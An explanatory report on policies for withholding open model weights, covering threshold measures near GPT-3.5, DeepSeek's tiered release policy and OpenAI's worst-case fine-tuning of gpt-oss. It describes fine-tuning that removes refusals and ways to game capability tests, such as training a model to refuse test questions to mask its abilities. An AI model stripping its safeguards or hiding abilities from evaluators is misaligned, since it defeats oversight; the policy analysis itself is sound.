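# Capability thresholds for withholding full-precision model weights, and releasing quantized or red-teamed checkpoints instead

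## What it means to release a model's weights, and the case for releasing a lesser version

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers choose an architecture, which is the layout of the calculations, and then train the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model.

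AI developers have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether to publish weights. Publication lets outsiders study a model's internals and adapt it to their needs, but it also helps people who want to use the model for fraud, cyberattacks or worse. Under one proposed compromise, the developer of a model above a certain level of ability keeps the original weights private and publishes a lesser version. This might be a quantized copy, in which the developer has rounded the weights to save space. It might instead be a red-teamed copy, which testers have tried to misuse and the developer has then trained to refuse the requests that worked. The threshold in the original proposal was near GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT.

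### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A model with 70 billion weights, also called parameters, is stored as a list of 70 billion numbers. The developer usually keeps the master copy at 16 bits per number, which is what "full precision" means here. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up about 140 gigabytes. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4, by rounding it to the nearest of a small set of values. Four bits allow only 16 different patterns, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. The 4-bit file shrinks to roughly 35 gigabytes but still holds 70 billion weights, each a coarser approximation of the original. Engineers developed quantization to save memory and money, and its use as a safety measure came later.

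Training a model of this size takes weeks or months, and the developer saves the weights at intervals as checkpoints. The 70-billion-parameter model may have dozens of checkpoints, all with the same architecture and number of weights, differing only in the weights' values. "Releasing the model" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies the checkpoint and its precision.

The base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns from a huge body of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, and it has not been trained to refuse requests. Further training turns it into an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then rank alternative replies by quality. The company used the rankings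 to train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies, and used the scores to adjust the chat model. One aim was to make ChatGPT reject inappropriate requests, though OpenAI admitted at launch that it would sometimes answer harmful ones. Training a model to refuse is called safety tuning. It changes the same 70 billion numbers that hold everything else the model has learned, rather than adding a separate safeguard to the file.

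Safety tuning is one use of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a relatively small amount of data. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that six large companies sold fine-tuning as a service or had announced plans to. Anyone who has a model's published weights can fine-tune it without such a service and for any purpose, including to stop it from refusing requests.

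Adjusting all 70 billion weights takes a great deal of memory, because the training software keeps several extra numbers for every weight. Adapters avoid most of that memory use. In the common kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original weights stay frozen and the trainer learns a small correction to them. Suppose one block of the model is a square matrix *W* of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, about 67 million. The trainer learns two thin matrices, *B* with 8,192 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and the model then computes with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The two thin matrices hold 262,144 numbers in total, about 0.4 per cent of the block. People can share these matrices as a small file, separately from the model.

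### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer can let the public use a model without releasing its weights. Through an API (application programming interface), a customer's software sends text to the developer's servers and receives the model's reply. A chat website works in much the same way. Stanford HAI gives GPT-4 as an example of this limited access, Meta's Llama 2 as a model with widely available weights, and Google DeepMind's Flamingo as one that only its developer can use.

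Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over them. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) centre their case for caution on this point in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, warning that there is no "undo" function if serious harm follows. A developer that discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a person exploiting the flaw has good reason not to. Seger and colleagues also held that no reliable method existed to stop people from bypassing a downloaded model's safeguards.

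A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor how the model is used. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that was gathering views on open weights, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. If the hackers had run the models on their own machines, OpenAI would have had no activity on its servers to detect. OpenAI sells API access and so benefits from this conclusion, but the mechanism is clear regardless of who describes it.

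A little control over a model may remain after its weights are published, depending on the model's size. The NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal take-down requests work. This complicates the case for releasing a quantized copy instead, because cutting a model from 140 gigabytes to 35 lets more people run it privately. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes the general point that the effects of publishing a component depend partly on who has the resources to use it, and in that respect a quantized copy is a more open release than the original.

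The case for publishing weights rests mostly on research. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* sampled papers that relied on closed models and found that researchers did almost nothing with them except send prompts and read the outputs. With the weights, they can also retrain a model and examine its internal workings. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build and publish a model like GPT-3, defended its plan by arguing that important safety research needs the model itself. It also claimed that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 came with the paper describing it, because the paper showed other well-funded groups how simple the recipe was. That percentage is a rhetorical estimate with no calculation behind it. But even EleutherAI accepted a limit to openness, saying in the same statement that it would not have released a model of a quadrillion parameters if it had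 obtained one, since nobody could know what such a system might do.

### The precedents: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages, but declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI instead gave researchers a much smaller version with 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million). In May it released a 355-million-parameter version and gave selected partners early access to the two larger ones. It released the 774-million version in August, by which time it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this staged release, and its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of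 Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

Findings from two outside partners bore on OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The small final increase made OpenAI more inclined to release it. However, a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 could generate propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI released the full model anyway, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far and acknowledging that it could not be aware of every threat. Nine months without visible misuse is weak evidence of safety, and credibility scores measure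 how believable a text is rather than how much harm it could do. OpenAI's reasoning is still useful despite the weak data. It asked how much the next model would add to what people could already do, which the field now calls marginal risk.

A year later, the company changed course with GPT-3 and offered access only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for its research, the models were too large and expensive for most people to run, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. It opened the service as a private beta, reviewed applications before they went live, and cut off customers whose uses it judged harmful. Only the third reason concerns safety, and quantization has since weakened the one about size.

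GPT-3.5 is a series of models that OpenAI developed from this line. ChatGPT, launched on November 30, 2022, was a fine-tuned version of a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. Some months later, OpenAI offered the model used in ChatGPT to developers as gpt-3.5-turbo, again through the API. It never published the weights of any GPT-3.5 model. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, VentureBeat and Fortune (2025) both reported that they were its first open language models since GPT-2. People outside the company therefore know GPT-3.5 almost entirely through its outputs, so "near GPT-3.5" can only mean near it in performance.

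### The proposal as an argument

Written out, the proposal has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Above some level of capability, near GPT-3.5 in the original suggestion, a developer should withhold a model's full-precision weights.
2. A quantized or red-teamed checkpoint of the same model keeps most of the value that the full weights would have for research.
3. This checkpoint is harder to repurpose, meaning to turn to a harmful use that the developer tried to prevent.
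4. Its protections survive attempts to undo them.

Therefore the developer should publish the lesser checkpoint and keep the full-precision weights to itself.

The threshold in the first premise was cautious even for its time. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023, when GPT-4 was already on sale, that existing models had arguably not yet reached the critical level for the most extreme risks. OpenAI said in 2024 that even its most capable models at the time did not rate as especially risky. A defender of the lower threshold can answer that publication is permanent while methods for enhancing a published model keep improving, so the developer should stop well short of the level it fears. This is a reasonable argument for a margin of safety, but it doesn't establish how wide the margin should be. The newer release rules of large developers also mostly refer to particular dangerous abilities, such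 as help with weapons or hacking, whereas this proposal refers to a model.

The premises about research value and repurposing are in tension, because a safety researcher who fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model to test whether its refusals hold is doing the same thing, technically, as an attacker. For both premises to be true, research must need something that misuse does not, or the lesser checkpoint must impair one much more than the other. Quantization rounds every weight by the same rule, whatever the weight is for, so it is not an obvious way to achieve this. Red-teaming at least targets harmful uses, but it changes how readily the model answers and may well leave the underlying knowledge in place.

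Much then depends on the fourth premise. A red-teamed checkpoint could refuse every dangerous request at release and stop refusing them after someone else fine-tunes it. A developer might repair a failed safeguard behind an API within a week, but safeguards in published weights have to withstand anyone who tries to remove them, for as long as copies exist. OpenAI warned in 2024 that a malicious user with the weights can often remove safeguards. It suggested that if a future model posed severe risks, making an open release safer might depend on strengthening society's defences against misuse. It also recommended that developers test an open model after modifying it in the ways an attacker feasibly might, because such changes could enhance the model's harmful capabilities.

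Together, the premises would show that the lesser checkpoint is safer than the full-precision weights, but not that it is safe enough to publish. The developer can also publish nothing, or give researchers and auditors supervised access, as Seger and colleagues suggest for very capable models. And where equally capable weights are already free to download, as they now are for anything near GPT-3.5, withholding one more set prevents very little harm.

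The proposal differs from staged release, though in both the public first gets something less than the best model. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 was a separate model that had never learned what the large one had, whereas a quantized copy of the 70-billion-parameter model starts with everything the original learned and loses whatever the rounding destroys. Staged release was also meant to end with the full weights if nothing went wrong, but the lesser checkpoint may be all the public ever gets. (People now also use "staged release" more loosely, for opening an API to a few customers before the rest.) The gpt-oss models are closer to GPT-2's small siblings, because they were weaker models in their own right and not degraded copies of GPT-5. Brooks (2025) points out in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that OpenAI approved their release partly because they were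 behind the best closed models, including its own GPT-5, which it released two days later.

API access differs more sharply, because the developer keeps the weights and can change its mind. A company might combine the two by selling API access to the 140-gigabyte original and publishing the 35-gigabyte copy. It could then keep correcting the original, but could not fix mistakes in copies people had already downloaded.

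## How a threshold near GPT-3.5 could be defined

A developer that wants to withhold models "near GPT-3.5" needs a measure and a cut-off. The measure could be a score on a standard test, the amount of computing used in training, a ranking against other models, or success at particular harmful tasks. Some real models would fall above the cut-off on one measure and below it on another, so the choice of measure affects which models are withheld. Companies normally want high scores, but one that hopes to publish its weights would want its model to fall just below the cut-off.

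### Benchmark scores

Under the simplest rule, a model counts as GPT-3.5-class if it scores at least as well as GPT-3.5 on a named test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives two GPT-3.5 scores that could serve as the threshold, 70.0 per cent on MMLU and 48.1 per cent on HumanEval. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25 per cent. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems, and an answer counts only if the program passes automatic tests.

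Running either test costs very little compared with training a model, but neither is exact. If the questions are a random sample of what a model might face, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.8 points on MMLU and nearly 8 points on HumanEval. A model that scores 42 per cent on HumanEval is therefore hard to distinguish from GPT-3.5.

The way a tester writes the questions also affects the score. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) states that putting two hash marks before each question noticeably improved the results of Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on many benchmarks. Microsoft left the marks out so that every model got the same prompts. A developer that wanted a low score could choose prompts that worsened its model's results, and an outsider would have trouble proving bad faith.

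A developer can also change a model's score by changing its training data. Microsoft removed some factual trivia from Phi-3-mini's training text, such as the results of particular football matches, to leave more of the small model's capacity for reasoning. Phi-3-mini scored 64.0 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, against 85.8 for GPT-3.5. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 82.5 against 78.1 for GPT-3.5. Microsoft was trying to build a good small model, but the same technique would let a developer score below a threshold set on a knowledge test while keeping most of the model's reasoning ability. Scores can also be too high when the training text contains test questions. OpenAI found parts of the BIG-bench benchmark in GPT-4's training data and dropped it from the published results.

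A usable rule would also have to name the version of GPT-3.5, the test and the exact prompts, because reported scores vary. Microsoft tested the version that OpenAI released in November 2023 and recorded 71.4 per cent on MMLU and 62.2 per cent on HumanEval. The HumanEval score is 14 points above the one OpenAI had published eight months earlier, though different test procedures may account for part of the gap.

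### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models there is a standard approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. For every token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs, applies the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure.

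A developer can do this calculation in a minute, even before training starts, when none of the other measures is available. The calculation is harder for outsiders. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, explains that developers often do not report the inputs plainly.

GPT-3.5 is an awkward reference point because OpenAI never published its size or how long it was trained. The models before and after it give rough bounds. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *Compute-intensive models* estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, with a 90 per cent interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. If GPT-3.5's training compute fell between GPT-3's and that central estimate, it could lie anywhere in a 67-fold range, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That number is a guess, but it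 can stand in for a compute threshold here.

When the inputs needed to calculate a model's compute are missing, researchers sometimes estimate it from the model's benchmark scores, as with the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus in the same table. If a regulator estimated GPT-3.5's compute this way, the resulting compute threshold would be a benchmark threshold expressed in units of compute.

Even with full records, there is more than one way to count training compute. DeepSeek made its V2.5 model by merging two earlier models that shared part of their training, and the table's compilers chose to count the shared part once. For Meta's Chameleon-34B, they got 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the hours of chip time and 1.88 × 10²⁴ from the parameters and tokens, and used an average. A developer could also have a large model write training text for a small one, as Microsoft did with Phi-3, and the formula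 leaves out the computing the large model used.

The most serious problem with a threshold fixed at GPT-3.5's training compute is that it would let through more capable models every year. MIRI (2024), an AI safety research institute, observed that training methods keep improving, so developers need less and less compute to reach the same performance.

### Rankings and human preference

A developer could average many tests to rely less on any one. In Microsoft's comparison, GPT-3.5 averages 72.8 across 20 benchmarks. A company would find it harder to push down this average than a single score, though it could still argue about which tests to include and how to weight them.

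Human preference is another way to compare models. People see two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the better one. A model would reach GPT-3.5's level if people chose its answers at least half the time. In the test that OpenAI reported, with 5,214 prompts from its users, people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 per cent of them. Leaderboards often convert such results into ratings like those in chess, where the chance that model A beats model B is

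*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A 70.2 per cent win rate corresponds to a gap of about 149 points. "Near GPT-3.5" could then mean within, say, 50 points of it, or a win rate against it of between 43 and 57 per cent.

This method needs thousands of human judgements and a working copy of GPT-3.5, which only OpenAI can supply and which it can retire at any time. People's preferences also depend on style, so a developer could lower its model's rating by making its answers short and dull, without removing any knowledge. Safety tuning could have a similar effect, since people may mark down a model that refuses their requests. A red-teamed checkpoint might therefore rank below GPT-3.5 while keeping all the capabilities that made the developer worry about releasing the original.

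### Success at harmful tasks

The remaining approach is to test dangerous capabilities directly. A developer would list some dangerous tasks, such as writing phishing messages aimed at particular people, and measure how often GPT-3.5 succeeds at them or how much it helps a person attempting them. Any model that did at least as well would meet the threshold.

Testing directly for harms comes closest to the threshold's purpose, and it costs the most. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum post whose author endorsed it only about 50 per cent, describes a proper test, in which evaluators would look for "significant novel harms". They would have every advantage that a user of the published weights has, including fine-tuning, outside software and paid access to stronger models. To show that a harm is novel, they would also need a comparison group working without the model.

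In the post's example, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on virology data gave participants at one hackathon useful information about obtaining a dangerous influenza virus. But nobody knew how well they would have done with an ordinary internet search, so the exercise could not show that Llama 2 had added anything.

A commenter on the post objected that there are too many possible harms for any evaluator to certify a model as free of them all. The author similarly worried that a model might be harmless when combined with the best AI systems available at its release, but become dangerous a few months later when combined with a better one. A benchmark score at least stays the same after release. The easiest way to game a harm test is to train the model to refuse the test questions, so a refusal should not count as evidence of inability. There is also no agreed list of harmful tasks with a GPT-3.5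 score attached, so this rule has no numeric threshold for now.

### Four models and their verdicts

The table applies the measurable rules to four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. Meta published the training lengths of its two Llama models, which are rounded here, and the scores for Llama 2. The other scores come from Microsoft's tests, which used the same procedure for every model. The thresholds are GPT-3.5's MMLU and HumanEval scores as published by OpenAI in March 2023, its average across Microsoft's 20 tests, and the rough compute midpoint.

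| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (line: 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | MMLU (line: 70.0) | HumanEval (line: 48.1) | 20-test average (line: 72.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³, below | 68.9, below | 29.9, below | not tested |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45 billion | not published | unknown | 70.5, above | 37.8, below | 66.8, below |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³, below | 66.5, below | 60.4, above | 67.3, below |
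| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²², below | 68.8, below | 58.5, above | 69.7, below |

Mixtral is above the threshold on MMLU but below it on programming, while Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini are below it on MMLU but above it on programming. A developer that withheld any model above the threshold on either test would withhold three of the four models, but if it withheld only models above the threshold on both, it could publish all four.

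The clearest mismatch between compute and test scores is between Llama 2 70B and Phi-3-mini, whose MMLU scores differ by a tenth of a point even though Llama 2 took 11 times as much compute to train. Lowering the compute threshold to GPT-3's 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP would put Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B above it but still leave Phi-3-mini below it. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of Llama 2 70B's parameters but took nearly as much compute, because Meta trained it on far more text. A limit on parameters would therefore miss it too.

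Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 13 billion of its 45 billion parameters to process each token. The compute formula should use the smaller number, as *Compute-intensive models* does for DeepSeek's models of this type. But Mistral, the French company behind Mixtral, has not published the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot complete the calculation.

If the developer switches to Microsoft's scores for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the thresholds become 71.4 on MMLU and 62.2 on HumanEval, and every model in the table falls below both. Microsoft still had some grounds for describing Phi-3-mini as rivalling GPT-3.5, because the two scored almost the same on MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations (8.38 for Phi-3-mini and 8.35 for GPT-3.5). A company could therefore use the same results to advertise its model as equal to GPT-3.5 and to tell a regulator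 that it was not.

### Cases close to the line

Suppose a model scores 67 per cent on MMLU as released, and 73 per cent after someone fine-tunes it or connects it to a search engine. A rule about the released file would let it through. That would make little sense for published weights, since anyone can make the change the next day. It is better to define a model's level as the highest score that anyone can reach by modifying it within a stated budget:

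*S*_B(*m*) = the maximum score of any version of *m* that costs no more than *B* to make.

The developer withholds *m* if *S*_B(*m*) reaches the threshold. The hard part is then choosing *B*, but even a small budget can allow a lot of training. Google used only 0.2 per cent of the original training compute to turn its 540-billion-parameter PaLM model into an instruction-following version, Flan-PaLM. An addition of that size would barely change the total counted towards a compute threshold.

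The most important case for the proposal is a quantized copy that scores near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70 on MMLU, the full-precision model scores 70.4, and its 4-bit copy scores 69.6. A rule that treats each checkpoint separately would forbid releasing the original but allow the copy, even though the difference is within the test's margin of error. The developer could also try several ways of rounding until one produced a score below 70. The compute rule treats both checkpoints the same because they come from the same training run. Under the budget rule, the copy counts as above the threshold if a little fine-tuning would recover the lost accuracy.

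The proposal permits the release of a quantized copy even if that copy still scores above the threshold, so it does not require quantization to lower the score. A developer that wants to rely on a lower score would have to show that the drop is much larger than the measurement error and that it lasts after fine-tuning.

General measures work poorly for narrow models. Two of MMLU's 57 subjects are chemistry, so a model that answered every question in those two correctly and guessed the rest would score about 27 per cent, far below GPT-3.5, even if it were dangerously good at designing toxic compounds. A compute threshold could also miss such a model, since a specialist model may be small. It could also cover models unrelated to chatbots. The Arc Institute and its partners used about 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the guess for GPT-3.5, to train Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA that cannot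 answer questions in English. A developer could tell whether a specialist model should stay private only by testing it on specific harmful tasks.

### The 2023 proposals for a low line

The clearest public proposal near this level came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, D.C. In 2023 it wanted the US government to license frontier AI development, and one of its criteria for "frontier" was a score of 70 per cent on MMLU. The plan would have given a regulator authority over development as well as the publication of weights. The center's representatives explained the number in an online exchange with critics.

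The Center based its threshold on Llama 2, not GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was then the best open-weight model, scoring 68.9 per cent on the MMLU benchmark, and the Center saw little point in regulating anything weaker because people could simply use Llama 2 instead. Above that level, it thought someone might plausibly build a model up into something dangerous. It said that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but it wanted a regulator to have the power to refuse models well before they reached that point, with a fast-track exemption for clearly safe ones.

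One participant defended caution by estimating a roughly 5 per cent chance that a model with only 1,000 times GPT-3.5's training compute would pose a risk of catastrophe. Another pointed out that a fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time. If better methods double the value of a given amount of compute every year, 10²⁴ FLOP in ten years will achieve what about 10²⁷ FLOP achieves today. On that view, a regulator should start with a low limit and keep lowering it.

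Critics thought a threshold of 70 per cent was far too low. One said that ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 scored about that much and was nowhere near catastrophic. Another said that dozens of fine-tuned Llama 2 models already exceeded the threshold and were "laughably far from threats". A search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, returned 3,276 results, and critics feared that a regulator would either obstruct this harmless work or approve everything without checking it. The Center dropped a separate criterion, training on more than a trillion tokens, after critics showed that it would cover most recent open models. It also promised to exempt open models that were already public.

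Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, rejected model licensing at any capability threshold. He compared models to computers and pens, general-purpose tools that can always be misused, and argued that governments should regulate harmful uses instead. He also feared that restricting access to full models would concentrate power in the few companies that held them. That is a serious concern for rules that cover the most powerful models, but a weaker objection to withholding one model that has close substitutes. Regulating uses also does little to stop people the authorities cannot find.

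The stronger objection to a threshold at GPT-3.5 is that nobody had shown a serious harm that depended on a model of this level. *Thoughts on open source AI* put Llama 2 slightly below GPT-3.5 and concluded that access to it probably enabled no significant new harm. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) also called for more attention to marginal risk. Even Seger and colleagues would have held back only highly capable models whose extreme risks outweighed the benefits. The hackathon showed that weak studies cannot prove a model is harmless. Still, a proposal to restrict thousands of useful models should rest on more than the possibility that one of them could become dangerous after further work.

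No law or developer's policy appears to have barred the publication of weights at GPT-3.5's level. The best-known legal thresholds are much higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order and a California bill both used 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, according to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*. These are roughly 40 times and 4 times the guess for GPT-3.5. The order has since been revoked, and California's governor vetoed the bill. The order also applied only to models with "at least tens of billions of parameters", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, so Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini would have been exempt on size alone. By April 2025, the Center for AI Policy (2025) was presenting its own model legislation as a framework for the most powerful AI systems.

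### When public models passed GPT-3.5

Open-weight models reached GPT-3.5's original MMLU score within a year of ChatGPT's launch, if the commenter's count of fine-tuned Llama 2 models is right. Mixtral scored half a point above it in December 2023, which is within the margin of error. The result was no longer in doubt by the spring of 2024, when Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium scored 78.0 on MMLU against 71.4 for the November version of GPT-3.5. Phi-3-medium also tied with that version on HumanEval and beat it on the 20-test average by 76.7 to 72.8.

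In April 2024 Microsoft also reported running a copy of Phi-3-mini, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, on an iPhone 14 with no internet connection. The copy was about 1.8 gigabytes and produced more than 12 tokens, or around nine words, a second. The scores in the table are for the model before rounding, so the phone version's exact level depends on how much accuracy it lost. But a regulator enforcing a threshold near GPT-3.5 would by then have had to control files small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

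Phi-3-mini also shows that a model in 2026 needs at most 3.8 billion parameters to come within about three points of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's 20-test average. Better training data and methods have probably lowered that number in the two years since.

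## Where developers and governments draw the line now

Developers that publish rules for releasing weights now mostly base them on particular harms rather than general ability. Under an absolute rule, a developer withholds weights if the model could materially help someone cause severe harm. Under a relative rule, it withholds them if the model is more dangerous than those anyone can already download. If a downloadable model can already help an amateur make a chemical weapon, a second model with the same ability fails the absolute rule but passes the relative one.

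Governments face the same choice when they assess foreign models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities, not just by how far they trail American ones. A model six months behind could still be dangerous if the leading models of six months ago could already help with a serious cyberattack.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, released the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The document covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company classifies a model separately in each area, regardless of its overall ranking. A model with mediocre general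 scores can therefore be placed in the strictest level because of its hacking ability.

The level depends on how the model compares with the strongest open-weight model and with the most capable models overall, including private ones.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | An assessment that confirms this level |
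| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict protective measures, a test without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that leaves a documented safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. For models at L2 and L3, the company must judge how close a release would come to that line. L1 is a relative rule, under which a model can be released if it is weaker than something already public. L3 adds an absolute rule, under which DeepSeek may still publish a frontier model if it can show that the release would stay far enough from the red line.

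*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in a given channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A company can screen requests and replies on its own website with separate filters, but these do not come with the downloaded weights. DeepSeek therefore tests models with those filters switched off. TechNode describes this as a requirement for all open-weight candidates, while 程 lists it among the conditions for L2. Switching off the filters is a weaker test than retraining the model to stop refusing, because it leaves the model's own refusals in place.

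For each harm, DeepSeek records its severity and likelihood, the uncertainty in both, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The ethics committee that decides whether DeepSeek can release its product is made up largely of the company's own staff, with at least seven members drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. According to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, outside experts may join the committee, and the company will review the policy at least once a year.

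If a model's safety margin is too small, DeepSeek may delay its release, replace it with another version or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia. The last two options resemble the proposal to publish a lesser checkpoint. DeepSeek could also sell access to the original, because it assesses its website and API separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) stresses that approval for the API does not extend to publishing the weights, and that DeepSeek has not announced that it will close any particular model.

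The main weakness is the red lines. DeepSeek acknowledges that they rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, as Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports. According to 程, the whole industry has yet to solve the problem of measuring the safety margin. Without such a measurement, an outsider cannot tell whether DeepSeek has applied its rule strictly or leniently.

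The policy is still a clear change from the company's earlier practice. In September 2025, SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that DeepSeek had run such tests internally, when Chinese companies did not announce their findings. Actualno cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. DeepSeek now promises to summarise its results, including any external ones, in the model card for each release. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a safety organisation that DeepSeek had commissioned, published an assessment of DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 model.

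### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied both an absolute and a relative test before it published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the model as released, and an attacker can retrain it. The OpenAI researchers therefore retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

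They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. First they trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then made a biology version, with extra training in web browsing and on specialist material. They also made a cybersecurity version, trained on 264 puzzles from capture-the-flag hacking contests, in which players break into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

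For the absolute comparison they used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High", the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could otherwise get. The relative comparison was with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. These were the results on OpenAI's four main biology tests:

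| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about creating a biological threat | 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
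| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The released, safety-tuned model scored about zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of 20 per cent, so testing only the released model would have missed this ability. But even the fine-tuned version scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols.

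SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts in private, for instance while searching public code for flaws, but would risk detection when attacking a live system.

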